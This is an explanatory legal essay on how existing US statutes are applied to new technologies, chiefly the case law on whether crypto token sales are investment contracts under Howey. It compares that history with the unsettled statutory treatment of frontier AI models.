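# Applying Existing Statutes to Frontier AI: What the Crypto Classification Cases Show

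## What a classification dispute is and who decides it

A classification dispute is over whether a thing or activity falls within a term defined in a statute, and so under that statute's rules. In the United States, such disputes are a common way of governing a new technology before Congress writes a law for it. From 2017 to 2025, federal agencies and courts argued over whether crypto tokens were "securities" under statutes of 1933 and 1934. In 2025 and 2026, similar arguments began over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that develop them. The questions are whether letting someone abroad use a model is an "export", whether an American AI developer can be a "supply chain risk", and whether a chatbot is a "product".

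Classification disputes are older than computers, and Chief Justice John Roberts discussed two early ones in the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). In 1941 the Court had to decide whether a railroad that burned coal, and had arrangements with several mines, was a coal "producer" under the Bituminous Coal Act of 1937. The railroad wanted to be classified as one because the Act exempted coal that a producer used itself. In 1944 newspaper publishers denied that the newsboys who sold their papers were "employees", because employees had a right to bargain collectively. In both cases the agency in charge had already decided the question, and the Court let its decision stand.

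### Definitions and the duties behind them

A regulatory statute's force depends mostly on its definitions. Its duties fall on whoever makes, sells or handles the defined thing, and there are penalties for breaking them. The agency Congress put in charge has power over the defined thing and little else, so a dispute about whether something fits the definition is often a dispute about whether the agency has any authority over it.

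A crypto token is an entry on a blockchain, a ledger of transactions copied across many computers around the world so that no bank or government has to vouch for who owns what. Bitcoin is the best known. Many companies have also created their own tokens and sold them to the public to raise money. Two federal agencies have claimed authority over parts of this market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices brokers, stock exchanges and fraud on investors. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees trading in futures and similar contracts on commodities such as oil and gold. Shumunov explains in *Cryptic Conundrum* that the CFTC treats Bitcoin as a commodity and the SEC agrees that it is not a security, but the SEC has classified many other tokens as securities. The tax authorities treat crypto as property. These positions don't contradict each other, because each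 statute has its own definitions and one object can fall under several.

If a company sells the public a new token that is a security, it must register the sale with the SEC or qualify for an exemption. Registration means publishing its finances and the risks to buyers. The platform where people trade the token must register as an exchange, and the firms that handle their orders must register as brokers. A company that skips registration may have to refund buyers, and the SEC can sue it for penalties and a court order to stop. If the token is not a security, none of these duties apply. The CFTC can still pursue fraud and manipulation in commodity trading, but fraud law applies after somebody has lost money, whereas registration requires disclosure before anyone buys. Shumunov cites an FBI estimate that consumers lost $5.6 billion to crypto fraud in 2023, about 71% of it to investment scams.

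Congress sometimes writes statutes to cover things that do not yet exist. *Major Technological Questions* (Abramowicz and Duffy 2024) gives the example of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which requires approval for "any new drug". A chemist who invents a molecule tomorrow knows roughly how the Act will apply to it. The Communications Act of 1934 and the securities statutes were not designed this way. Their drafters foresaw neither the internet nor crypto, though the statutes can be read literally to cover both. Abramowicz and Duffy compare the words of an old statute to a hook on a wall, which often holds coats its maker never had in mind but sometimes breaks.

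They advise courts to leave a major new technology outside an old statute unless there is a clear sign that the legislature meant to reach it. They argue that early regulation may stop a technology before anyone learns what it is good for, and that legislators write better rules after watching it in use. They accept that this approach would mostly lead to less regulation. The argument is weaker where the legislature chose a broad term on purpose. The securities statutes list stocks and bonds, but also the "investment contract", a catch-all term that courts apply through the Supreme Court's 1946 Howey test (money invested in a common enterprise, with profits expected from others' efforts). When Congress adds a term like that, it has arguably decided to cover things it could not foresee.

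### How an agency asserts coverage

An agency that believes an old statute covers something new can act on that belief in several ways, and its choice affects how quickly the law has practical effect and which court, if any, reviews the agency's interpretation.

A rule is the most formal option. The agency publishes a draft, takes public comments, answers the main objections and issues a final text that binds everyone in the field. This often takes more than a year. A company that objects can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), the general statute on how federal agencies act and how courts review them. It usually sues in a district court, though some statutes send the challenge straight to an appeals court. The time limit is six years, and the Supreme Court held in *Corner Post* (2024) that it runs from the day the rule first injures the company that sues. Shumunov notes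 that a newly formed company can therefore challenge a rule that is decades old.

In an enforcement suit, the agency doesn't draft a rule or take comments. It alleges before a judge that a company broke the statute, and the classification question comes up as one element of the case. The SEC mostly took this approach to crypto. Shumunov, writing just before the second Trump administration took office, found no SEC regulation made specifically for crypto, only suits under the old statutes, including one against the trading platform Coinbase for failing to register. The SEC could once bring many such cases before its own in-house judges, but under *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), defendants have a right to a jury when the agency seeks civil penalties for securities fraud, so it must bring those cases in federal court.

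Guidance takes even less work to issue. An agency can explain how it reads the statute in a report, a staff statement or a page of questions and answers. Guidance is not formally binding, so it often doesn't count as "final" agency action, which is generally the only kind the APA lets companies challenge in court. A company that disagrees either complies anyway or waits for the agency to sue.

An agency may also write to a single company instead of making a general rule. The Commerce Department does this in export control with the is-informed letter, which tells the company that it now needs an export license. The letter takes effect at once, and competitors may never see it. Judicial review is limited here too, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the APA's judicial review provisions. The recipient is left mainly with constitutional claims and the argument that the department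 acted entirely outside its statutory authority.

### Who decides what the words mean

Cases that do reach a federal court can pass through three levels. A single district court judge hears the evidence and rules first. That ruling binds only the parties, and another judge on the same court may disagree with it. A panel of three judges on a court of appeals then considers the legal questions anew, and its decision binds every district court in its region, or circuit. The Supreme Court chooses which cases to hear, takes a few dozen a year, and often waits until circuits disagree. District judges wrote most of the crypto rulings on securities law, so those rulings have limited weight as precedent.

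In *Loper Bright*, herring-fishing companies challenged a National Marine Fisheries Service rule that made them pay for observers aboard their boats. They lost in the district court in 2021 and in the appeals court in Washington in 2022. In June 2024, more than four years after the agency issued the rule, the Supreme Court held that courts must decide for themselves what a statute means, rather than defer to an agency's reading because the statute is ambiguous. It sent the case back for the lower court to read the statute again, without deciding whether the rule was lawful.

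The older answer to who decides came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a classification dispute over the term "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. Under *Chevron*, a judge first asked whether Congress had settled the point. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading the agency offered, even when another reading seemed better. Lawyers call this acceptance of an agency's reading deference.

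Six justices overruled *Chevron* because Section 706 of the APA requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". In their view, even an ambiguous statute has a best reading, and judges must find it. The government had defended *Chevron* partly by arguing that agencies know their subjects and judges do not, which is probably its best argument when the subject is a new technology. Roberts replied that judges can learn from an agency without having to defer to it, and that a gap in a technical statute does not prove that Congress meant the agency to decide what the statute means.

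Under Section 706, courts can still overturn an agency's findings of fact and policy choices only on narrow grounds, such as a lack of substantial evidence or an arbitrary decision. An agency's legal reading still carries some weight under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), depending on how careful, well reasoned and consistent over time it is. A reading that changes with each new administration will carry little weight. Past decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* also stand.

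For new technologies, the most important power that agencies keep is the power Congress expressly delegates to them. Where a statute does this, the Court wrote, judges "must respect the delegation", though they still check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned its way to the result. In one of the Court's examples, nuclear plant operators must report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations", so the agency writes the definition. Other statutes give an agency flexibility by letting it regulate where it finds that "appropriate" or "reasonable". The export-control statute is closer to this kind, since it tells the executive branch to keep a list of controlled items and to revise it.

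In the token cases, *Loper Bright* changed less than Shumunov suggests by treating it as one more obstacle to regulating crypto, though it may be an obstacle for a future rule. The judges were already applying a test that the Supreme Court had written, and an agency's position in a lawsuit, with no rule behind it, seldom earned *Chevron* deference even when *Chevron* was good law.

### Frontier AI and the missing statute

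A frontier model is a very large neural network trained on enormous amounts of text and other data until it can write, program and carry out long tasks in most subjects. It is stored as a file of model weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell remote access through an app or a programming interface. The difference matters in law because a statute about goods that cross a border fits a downloaded file more easily than an answer sent from a remote server.

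As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general statute on frontier AI. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list last updated in August, had only one entry under enacted legislation, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which covers intimate images, including AI-made ones, published without the subject's consent. The closest bill to a general statute is the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which went to committee in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 and is listed as pending on LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page (2026). The office of Representative Obernolte, one of its sponsors, says it would create a system of transparency, independent evaluation and incident reporting for the largest developers, with one national standard replacing a patchwork of state rules. States are legislating in the meantime, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier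 AI Goes Federal* (2026) reported in June that a frontier-model safety bill had passed in Illinois.

The bill also shows how a definition can be written with the technology in mind. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by the Office of Representative Trahan, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain listed kinds. Under this definition, nobody would have to ask whether a model is like a bond or a crate of machine parts. People would still dispute the meaning of "foreseeable" and "materially contribute", so a purpose-built statute would not end classification disputes, but it would focus them on more relevant questions.

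It is unclear whether it will pass. In September the leaders of the House disagreed about whether Congress should regulate AI at all. According to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), Speaker Mike Johnson wanted the AI companies to regulate themselves, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted immediate legislation. The Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. Within weeks the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) released a letter complaining that the Senate was "acting too slowly", and Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*, described Van Hollen's plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies. These are plans for the Congress that meets in January 2027. The crypto experience gives little reason to expect it to act quickly. Some nine years after the SEC first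 applied the securities laws to tokens, the Clarity Act, a bill to divide crypto assets between the SEC and the CFTC, failed to advance in the Senate on 15 September, as CBS News reported in *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

### The questions in order

Until Congress acts, agencies and courts have to apply existing statutes. Someone judging a classification dispute does best to take the questions in the following order, because a "no" to an early question can make the later ones unnecessary.

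1. What do the words of the definition cover? The text comes first, along with any earlier decisions on it. If the term plainly leaves the new thing out, the agency loses there.
2. What exactly does the agency want to classify? With crypto it might be the token, a particular sale of the token or the platform that lists it. With AI it might be the weights, the service or a single answer, and a definition that fits one may not fit another.
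3. Does anyone own or control the thing? A duty to register needs somebody to do the registering, and a power over property needs property. Software that runs with no operator can fall inside the words of a statute and still leave the agency with no one to address.
4. Is the question "major"? Under the major questions doctrine an agency that claims power of vast economic and political significance must show clear authorization from Congress, so a reading that is good enough for an ordinary case may fail in a large one.
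5. Did the agency act properly? Even an agency that is right about the statute has to follow the required procedure, give reasons and let companies know what the law demands before it punishes them.

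## Applying the statutory definition: when a token sale is an investment contract

The Securities Act of 1933 lists mostly securities that an investor of the time would have recognized, such as notes, debentures and interests in oil and gas rights. It also includes a much looser catch-all term, "investment contract", and most crypto disputes depend on it. Neither the Act nor the congressional reports that came with it define the term. To decide whether a token sale is an investment contract, a judge has to start with the U.S. Supreme Court's definition in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946).

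### The orange groves

The Howey company owned citrus land in Lake County, Florida. It planted about 500 acres a year, kept half, and sold the other half to the public "to help us finance additional development". Many of the buyers were guests at a resort hotel the company owned nearby. Most lived outside Florida, worked in business or the professions, and lacked the skill and equipment to grow oranges.

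Each buyer received a deed to a narrow, unfenced strip of land, on which an acre was a single row of 48 trees. Of 42 buyers over about two years, 31 bought less than five acres each, averaging 1.33 acres. The company also offered buyers a service contract, usually for ten years with no right to cancel. Under this contract, a sister company took full possession of the strip, tended the trees, pooled everyone's fruit and paid each owner a share of the net profit. Owners could not go in and market their own crop without permission. The sellers told prospects that the groves had earned 20% in the 1943–44 season and that buyers could expect about 10% a year over ten years.

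Howey did not register with the SEC because, on paper, it was selling land. Two lower courts treated the deal as an ordinary land sale with a management agreement attached, but the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Frank Murphy noted that the term "investment contract" had appeared in state securities statutes, known as blue sky laws, before the federal Act. State courts had read the term broadly, and he reasoned that Congress had adopted their reading. He defined an investment contract as a "contract, transaction or scheme" in which people put money into a common enterprise and the promoter leads them to expect profits solely from the efforts of others. Howey's arrangement with its customers met that definition, and the transfer of land was "purely incidental". It made no difference that the land had value of its own, or that some customers had declined the service contract, since the Act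 covers offers as well as sales.

Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented. He pointed out that every buyer had inspected the property, that nobody had to hire the service company, and that two courts had already found the land and service contracts to be separate. He thought the SEC's view would have deserved great weight if Congress had left that finding to the agency instead of the trial judge.

### What proves each element

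Investment of money is the easiest element to prove, because the payment is usually recorded. Token buyers have often paid in Ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and defendants have generally accepted that this counts as an investment of money.

The common enterprise requirement is harder to apply, and the appeals courts do not all define it the same way. The most widely accepted version is horizontal commonality, in which the promoter pools the buyers' money and every buyer's return depends on the same venture. The owners in Howey were in this position because the company pooled their fruit. A brokerage firm that manages each client's account separately lacks this kind of commonality, since one client can profit while another loses money. The evidence of horizontal commonality is mostly bank records and the seller's written statements about how it would spend the proceeds. Some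 courts also accept strict vertical commonality, in which the buyers' fortunes are tied to the promoter's instead of to each other's.

Profit includes a rise in the price of the thing bought as well as dividends. Judges consider what a reasonable buyer would have expected, given the seller's statements and the terms of the sale. They treat the private motives of particular buyers as supporting evidence at most. Someone who buys a thing to use it is not an investor. In *United Housing Foundation v. Forman* (1975), the Supreme Court held that shares in a New York housing cooperative were not securities, although they were called stock, because the buyers wanted apartments.

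Later judges have dropped Murphy's word "solely" from the requirement that profits come from the efforts of others. The profits now need only depend on the promoter's essential managerial work, even if buyers do some work themselves. The usual proof is that the promoter has published a work plan or kept a large stake. One judge borrowed a thought experiment that two legal scholars call the Bahamas test, in which the sellers move to an island and stop working. If the buyers could still expect their profits, those profits did not depend on the sellers.

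### From groves to tokens

The SEC first applied the test to tokens in July 2017, in a report on The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum software. In 2016 the fund had sold tokens for Ether worth about $150 million. Token holders were to vote on which projects it backed and share in the returns. People who manage their own investment are not relying on anyone else, but the SEC found that these votes gave holders little real control. Curators chosen by the founders decided which proposals reached a vote, and thousands of anonymous holders could not easily organize. The SEC brought no charges, but its press release (SEC, 2017) warned other sellers that whether a sale involves a security depends on the economic realities of the transaction, regardless of the terminology or technology.

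The largest token sale to reach a judge was Telegram's. In early 2018 the messaging company raised $1.7 billion from 175 wealthy individuals and investment firms by promising them 2.9 billion tokens, called Grams, once it had built a new blockchain. Buyers estimated that its app, Messenger, had 180 to 200 million users, and the app brought in no revenue. Telegram accepted that its agreements with the 175 buyers were securities, but relied on an exemption for private sales to wealthy investors. It argued that the Grams would be a currency by the time anyone received them, and that what buyers then did with them was a separate matter.

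In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Telegram Group Inc* (2020), District Judge Castel treated the separate agreements as one scheme, as in *Howey*. He assessed it as of early 2018, when the buyers committed their money and no network existed. First-round buyers had paid about $0.38 a Gram and second-round buyers about $1.33, while Telegram's own pricing formula put a Gram at about $3.62 on launch. The first-round buyers had also agreed not to resell any Grams for at least three months after launch, and could not sell the last of them for 18 months. He reasoned that nobody would lock up millions of dollars on those terms to obtain a currency to spend. He also found that profits would depend on Telegram, because buyers expected wide adoption on account of its existing users, and an identical blockchain without the company's name would probably not have raised as much.

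On March 24, 2020, he barred Telegram from delivering the Grams. He also rejected the exemption, because the 175 buyers were a channel for getting the tokens to the public. The ruling was preliminary, finding only that the SEC was likely to win, and no appeals court reviewed it because Telegram settled in June. According to the SEC's *Telegram to Return $1.2 Billion to Investors and Pay $18.5 Million Penalty* (2020), the company admitted nothing and agreed to give up $1.224 billion, less what it had already repaid buyers.

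Kik, another messaging company without a profitable business, sold its tokens directly to the public. In 2017 it raised $50 million from 50 professional investors and then, starting the day after that sale closed, about $49.2 million in Ether from about 10,000 buyers. Its token, Kin, was supposed to become money for buying songs, games and other digital goods across many apps. When Kik distributed the tokens, holders couldn't buy anything with them and had only some stickers and a digital wallet that showed their balance.

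Judge Hellerstein (2020) ruled for the SEC without a trial in *U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission v. Kik Interactive Inc*. Kik had pooled the money it raised and spent it on its own operations and on the network that was supposed to give Kin value. Its chief executive had toured several cities telling people that the supply was limited and that those who put some aside early "could make a lot of money". He had also presented the three trillion tokens Kik kept for itself as a reason to trust the company to keep working. The law firm Seward & Kissel reports that Kik consented in October 2020 to a final judgment that included a $5 million penalty and a permanent order not to break the registration rules again. The penalty was about 5% of what Kik had raised.

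LBRY was a harder case for the SEC because its network worked. The company, based in New Hampshire, ran a blockchain for publishing videos and other files, and people spent its tokens to publish and to tip creators. The SEC alleged that LBRY took in more than $11 million in dollars, Bitcoin and services. In November 2022, Judge Paul Barbadoro accepted that some buyers wanted to use the tokens, but held that a company can still sell a useful token as an investment. LBRY had told buyers that its work would raise the token's value. It had also kept 400 million tokens, which he thought was enough by itself to lead buyers to expect the company to work to raise the price. The SEC at first sought about $22 million, but LBRY was almost out of money, and the final penalty in 2023 was $111,614.

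All three companies sold their own tokens and described what they would do to make the tokens valuable. The rulings are good evidence of how judges treat such sales, but weaker evidence about less similar cases.

### An invented sale

Suppose a company called Northgate plans a network on which people rent out spare disk space. It creates 1 billion tokens, which users will one day be able to spend on storage. It sells 400 million of them at 5 cents each to 5,000 buyers, raising $20 million. It keeps 300 million and sets aside the rest to reward people who supply disk space. The network does not work yet, but Northgate has published a plan to spend the $20 million on engineers over 18 months, and its founder tells a conference that early buyers should do very well.

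The buyers have paid $20 million, so there is an investment of money. There is also horizontal commonality, because Northgate puts all the money in one account, builds one network, and the buyers gain or lose in proportion to what they paid. If the token rises to 15 cents, a $1,000 purchase is worth $3,000 and a $10,000 purchase is worth $30,000. If the engineers fail, both are worth nothing. The average buyer has spent $4,000, enough for 80 years of storage if a household would spend $50 a year. Together with the founder's speech, this shows that people are buying for profit. That profit depends on engineers whom only Northgate employs. The tokens are therefore being sold as an investment contract, and unless Northgate registers the sale or finds an exemption, the buyers may be able to demand their $20 million back.

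If the network is already running on the day of the sale, that mostly affects the expectation of profit, and by itself it probably doesn't change the answer. If people still spend $4,000 each and Northgate still promises improvements, the case looks like LBRY. The answer changes when the sale starts to look like a sale of storage. For example, Northgate could offer tokens to anyone, at any time, for a fixed 5 cents, with a limit of $100 a year per customer. Buyers could not expect the price to rise, because nobody would pay 15 cents for a token that the company always sells for 5. Kik did limit purchases, to $4,393 a person, but only for the first 24 hours, and Hellerstein counted the lifting of the limit as evidence that Kik was inviting speculation.

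Even if Northgate had made no promises, with no published plan and no speech, it would probably still lose. Its buyers would still be paying for a network that doesn't exist and that only Northgate is in a position to build, and its 300 million tokens would give it an obvious reason to do so. Printed denials are no better than silence, since Telegram had posted a notice telling people not to expect any profit, and Castel gave it little weight against the discounts and the resale terms. The lack of promises matters when Northgate also has no work left to do. If the network is finished, Northgate has kept no tokens, and thousands of unconnected people run the computers, the price depends on supply and demand, as the price of gold does. Castel wrote that a token of this kind would probably not be a security, and noted that the SEC did not claim that Bitcoin was one.

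In the final variation, Northgate makes its original promises, but the buyer gets her $1,000 of tokens a year later on an exchange, where software matches anonymous orders. She may have read Northgate's plan, and her profit still depends on its engineers. But she can't tell whether her money went to Northgate or to another holder selling tokens, in which case none of it entered the common pool. In the Ripple and Terraform cases of 2023, judges in the same New York court disagreed about how much this matters.

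### Does an investment contract need a contract?

The statutory definition covers an "investment contract", and the words "transaction or scheme" come from Murphy's 1946 opinion, not from that definition. Castel nevertheless relied on "scheme" when he held that the security was the whole set of contracts and expectations around the Gram, and not the token, which he called little more than a string of characters. A critic can fairly object that judges are reading the 1946 opinion as if it were the statute. They also do so inconsistently, since they have kept "scheme" and dropped "solely", and both choices widen the law's reach. Abramowicz and Duffy apply their warning about new technology to old case law as well as to old statutes.

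Wessan, Iowa's solicitor general, and Pillari (2024) argue in *Problems with Rulemaking by District Court Enforcement Action* that a seller who owes the buyer nothing after the sale has not made an investment contract, because a contract needs a meeting of minds. A buyer of newly issued Apple stock gets part of the company and managers who owe duties to its owners, but a buyer of Bitcoin gets no such agreement because there is no company behind Bitcoin to make one. Wessan and Pillari add that someone who buys tokens to spend is no more an investor than a tourist who buys euros. They also object to the SEC's complaint against SafeMoon, which by their account tried to satisfy *Howey* by alleging that holders gained and lost together as the price moved. By that standard, almost any commodity would be a security.

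The facts of *Howey* give this argument some support. Howey offered its customers a ten-year contract that required the service company to tend their trees and pay them a share of the profits, so the Court never had to decide whether a sale with no continuing duties could be an investment contract. The Court held that an offer was enough, but the contract Howey offered included such duties.

Courts classify a sale by its substance rather than its form. The Justice Department, in its brief for the SEC in *SEC v. Edwards* (2004), quoted the Supreme Court's view that Congress meant to regulate investments whatever people called them. State judges were already disregarding form before 1933, and if Congress borrowed the term "investment contract" from them, it presumably borrowed their method too. In *SEC v. Kik*, the company's terms of use provided the tokens "as is" and disclaimed any further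 obligation. Judge Hellerstein held that a common enterprise does not require a continuing contractual duty, and that a judge may look at what the seller said and did outside the document. Otherwise a company could publicly promise to build something for buyers and then disclaim the promise in its terms of use. The principle can also defeat the SEC, as it did in *Forman*, where the "stock" was really a right to an apartment.

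The reply to the contract objection works best where a buyer dealt with the company that made the token. Telegram could hardly have raised the objection anyway, because its agreements obliged it to use "reasonable endeavours" to build a Gram wallet into Messenger. Kik's buyers had no such clause, but they had paid Kik after hearing its plans, and it seems fair to call that a bargain. Wessan and Pillari accept that some things sold as cryptocurrencies are investment contracts. The objection is strongest for tokens bought on an exchange. A judge can look past the paperwork only if the buyer and seller had some dealings to examine, and a buyer on an exchange may never have dealt with the company at all.

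## Deciding what is being classified: the token, the sale or the trading platform

Whether an exchange buyer has bought a security depends a good deal on what the judge is classifying. The judge might classify the token itself, the sale to that buyer, or the wider arrangement of promises, pooled money and software that gives the token its value. The judge might also classify the trading platform, which has to register as a securities exchange only if something traded there is a security. By 2024 the SEC no longer seriously disputed that a token on its own, like an orange grove, is not an investment contract. The other classifications remained in dispute, and four federal judges gave inconsistent answers between July 2023 and June 2024.

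### Ripple and the identity of the buyer

Ripple Labs promotes XRP, a token for moving money between countries. Its founders created 100 billion XRP in 2012 and gave 80 billion to the company, which sold XRP over the following years to pay its costs. The SEC sued Ripple in December 2020. On July 13, 2023, Judge Analisa Torres of the federal court in Manhattan decided most of the case, *SEC v. Ripple Labs*, on the written evidence. She sorted Ripple's transactions into groups and applied the Howey test to each group.

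Ripple sold about $728.9 million of XRP under written contracts with hedge funds, other professional buyers and customers of its payment service. Torres ruled that these sales were investment contracts because Ripple had pooled the proceeds, spent them on its business and on finding uses for XRP, and told these buyers that its work would raise the price. Some of them had also agreed not to resell for a set period, or to keep their resales below a share of XRP's trading volume. She reasoned, much as Castel had in the Telegram case, that buyers would not accept such terms for something they intended to use.

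Ripple had also sold about $757.6 million of XRP on exchanges, where software matched its orders with those of anonymous buyers. Torres ruled that these sales were not investment contracts, because the buyers did not know whom they were paying. Since 2017 Ripple's sales had made up less than 1% of worldwide XRP trading, so nearly everyone who bought on an exchange was paying some other holder. She accepted that many of them hoped for a profit, but held that this did not make their purchases investment contracts, since people sometimes buy a horse or a car with the same hope. She also saw no evidence that ordinary buyers had pieced together a promise from the many documents and statements Ripple had published over the years.

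Ripple also distributed about $609 million in XRP to employees as pay and to outside developers as grants. The recipients gave Ripple no money, so there was no investment of money. The SEC argued that Ripple was using them to get XRP to the public, but Torres answered that Ripple received nothing when they sold it.

Only about a third of the XRP, by value, therefore fell under the registration requirement. In August 2024 Torres ordered Ripple to pay a civil penalty of about $125 million and barred it from further unregistered sales of that kind. The SEC had asked for nearly $2 billion. Both sides appealed but dropped their appeals before the higher court ruled (SEC 2025).

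Torres's ruling is lopsided because registration exists to inform buyers who can't get the information themselves, yet she required it for sales to hedge funds and not for sales to the public. Her reasoning also seems to imply that Apple shares bought on a stock exchange aren't securities, since those buyers don't know who is selling either. A good reply to this second objection is that the statute lists "stock" as a security, so a share is a security whoever holds it, whereas an "investment contract" is a kind of dealing that a court has to find in each transaction. The first objection is harder to answer, except by saying that Congress, not a judge, would have to extend the definition.

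Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took a different view of the same token in a private suit, *In re Ripple Labs, Inc. Litigation* (2024). She dismissed part of the case but left a claim about misleading statements for trial. She would not rule, as a matter of law, that a reasonable exchange buyer expected profits from general trends in the crypto market and not from Ripple's efforts.

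### Terraform and the public campaign

Eighteen days after Torres's decision, Judge Jed Rakoff of the same Manhattan courthouse declined to follow it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ripple Ruling on Crypto Rejected by Federal Judge in Terra Case* (2023). His case concerned Terraform Labs, a Singapore company run by Do Kwon that had created several linked tokens. LUNA was the main token of its blockchain. UST was a stablecoin, a token meant to stay at one dollar, and holders could always exchange it for a dollar's worth of LUNA. When the arrangement collapsed in May 2022, holders lost about $40 billion.

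Rakoff accepted that UST and LUNA might not have been investment contracts in isolation, and that a stablecoin designed only to hold its value would give nobody a reason to expect profits. But the SEC alleged that holders had put nearly 75% of all UST into Anchor, a Terraform program that paid them interest, and that Terraform had marketed LUNA as a stake in the growth of its blockchain. He refused to put an "artificial barrier" between the tokens and the programs. He added that something that is not a security may become one as circumstances change.

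Rakoff then rejected the idea that the manner of sale matters. According to Dechert's *The Southern District of New York Splits* (2023), he relied on a public campaign that advertised the managers' skill, and the profits it would bring, to both ordinary buyers and institutions. Terraform had said that the proceeds of all its coins, wherever people bought them, would go back into the blockchain and benefit every holder. In his view, exchange buyers had "every bit as good a reason" to believe this as institutions did.

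The judges disagreed partly because their cases were at different stages. Torres was ruling on evidence, while Rakoff had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true, including the allegation that Terraform's campaign reached exchange buyers. But Rakoff kept his view after seeing the evidence, and in December 2023 he gave the SEC summary judgment on the unregistered sales. The judges also disagreed in principle about whether it matters that an exchange buyer does not know who the seller is. Torres treated this as close to decisive, while Rakoff thought it irrelevant because a buyer can rely on a company's public promises without knowing who is selling.

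### Coinbase and the ecosystem

The SEC had a harder case against Coinbase than against Ripple or Terraform because Coinbase had not created the tokens. Coinbase ran the largest American crypto trading platform, with more than 108 million customers, and the SEC sued it for operating as an exchange, a broker and a clearing agency (a firm that settles trades) without registering. Coinbase didn't dispute for the moment that its platform performed all three functions, so the question was whether at least one of the 13 tokens the SEC named was a security.

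In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Coinbase, Inc. et al*, heard by Judge Katherine Polk Failla (2024), the SEC conceded that the trades involved no continuing promise from a token's developer to the buyer and no sharing of profits. Coinbase conceded that some of its customers hoped for a rise in price and knew what the developers had said about their plans. The remaining dispute was almost entirely about what to classify. Coinbase wanted Failla to classify the trade, in which one stranger passes a token to another without any obligation attached, while the SEC wanted her to classify the whole venture that the buyer was joining.

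She chose the venture and called it the token's "ecosystem", meaning the blockchain, the programs built on it and the businesses that use them. One of her two main examples was SOL, the token of the Solana blockchain. Solana Labs sold about 177 million SOL to early investors for a little over $23 million between 2018 and early 2020, and raised over $314 million more in 2021. It said publicly that it would pool the proceeds to develop and market the network. It set aside 12.5% of the original 500 million tokens for its founders and advertised that it destroyed tokens to support the price. Her other example, CHZ, let sports fans buy votes on matters such as the design of a team's pennants. Its developers had told the public that demand would grow as more teams joined.

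Failla reasoned that the holders and the developer were in a common enterprise because every holder would lose if development stalled. Developers also aimed their promises at exchange buyers, and Coinbase passed these promises on by linking to the developers' plans from its own pages. Failla found no rule in the statute or in *Howey* that excluded all resales. She described a customer who buys a token as "buying into the token's digital ecosystem".

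Coinbase warned that by this logic the SEC could regulate almost any purchase made in hope of profit. Failla answered that a token differs from a commodity or a collectible such as a Beanie Baby because nobody can use a token apart from its network. This is the weakest step in the opinion, because Bitcoin can't exist without its network either, and the SEC agrees that Bitcoin is not a security. SOL differs from Bitcoin in that Solana Labs raised money and promised to work on the network, so the argument has to rest on the promoter's conduct, and dependence on a network adds little. Failla also had to assume that the allegations were true, and she did not finally decide whether any of the 13 tokens was sold as a security.

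### One company, two more objects

The SEC also challenged two Coinbase services, and Failla analyzed each one separately from the trading platform.

The first was staking. Many blockchains choose who may confirm new transactions from among people who lock up, or stake, some of their tokens as a deposit. The blockchain pays them in new tokens and takes part of the deposit if they do the job badly. On Ethereum the minimum deposit was worth about $60,000 when the SEC sued, and participants must also keep a computer running almost constantly. Coinbase let customers join with as little as $1. It pooled their tokens with its own, ran the computers or hired others to do so, kept 25% or 35% of the rewards and divided the rest among customers in proportion to their stakes. By the end of 2021 customers had committed about $28.7 billion.

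Coinbase argued that customers risked nothing, because they still owned their tokens, and that its own work was clerical. Failla disagreed on both points. Coinbase promised to replace tokens lost to penalties, but not when hackers or outside contractors were to blame. Running the software, keeping reserves and pooling tokens was the kind of work that affects what investors earn, and Coinbase had told customers that staking alone was "confusing, complicated, and costly". She held that the SEC had plausibly alleged an investment contract between Coinbase and its customers. That conclusion did not depend on whether any of the staked tokens was itself a security. Customers also dealt directly with Coinbase, so the difficulty about exchange buyers did not arise.

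The second was Coinbase Wallet, an app that stores tokens on the customer's own device and connects the customer to trading platforms run by others. Failla had already found that some of the tokens available through Wallet were plausibly sold as securities, but she dismissed the claim that Coinbase acted as a broker by offering the app. The statute defines a broker as someone in the business of "effecting transactions in securities for the account of others". Wallet compared prices and at times charged a 1% fee, but only the customer controlled the tokens and made the trading decisions. Coinbase could therefore be a broker for a token traded on its main platform but not for the same token traded through Wallet.

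### Binance and the identity of the seller

Binance operates the world's largest crypto exchange and also created its own token, BNB. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Binance Holdings Limited, et al* (2024), Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered five assets and programs. She let most of the case go forward, including the SEC's claims about BNB that Binance itself sold at and after the 2017 launch. She dismissed the claims about BNB that other holders had resold.

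The law firm Cahill (2024) reports that Jackson rejected the SEC's argument that a token comes to "embody" the investment contract, so that the contract passes with it from one holder to the next. Seward & Kissel's *SEC v. Binance* describes a tension she saw in the agency's position. The SEC had said that in the 2017 launch the investment contract lay in the way Binance offered BNB and not in BNB itself, so it could not easily say the opposite about resales. The firm also warns against reading the decision as a general rule that tokens stop being securities once they reach the resale market, since Jackson was ruling on what this complaint alleged.

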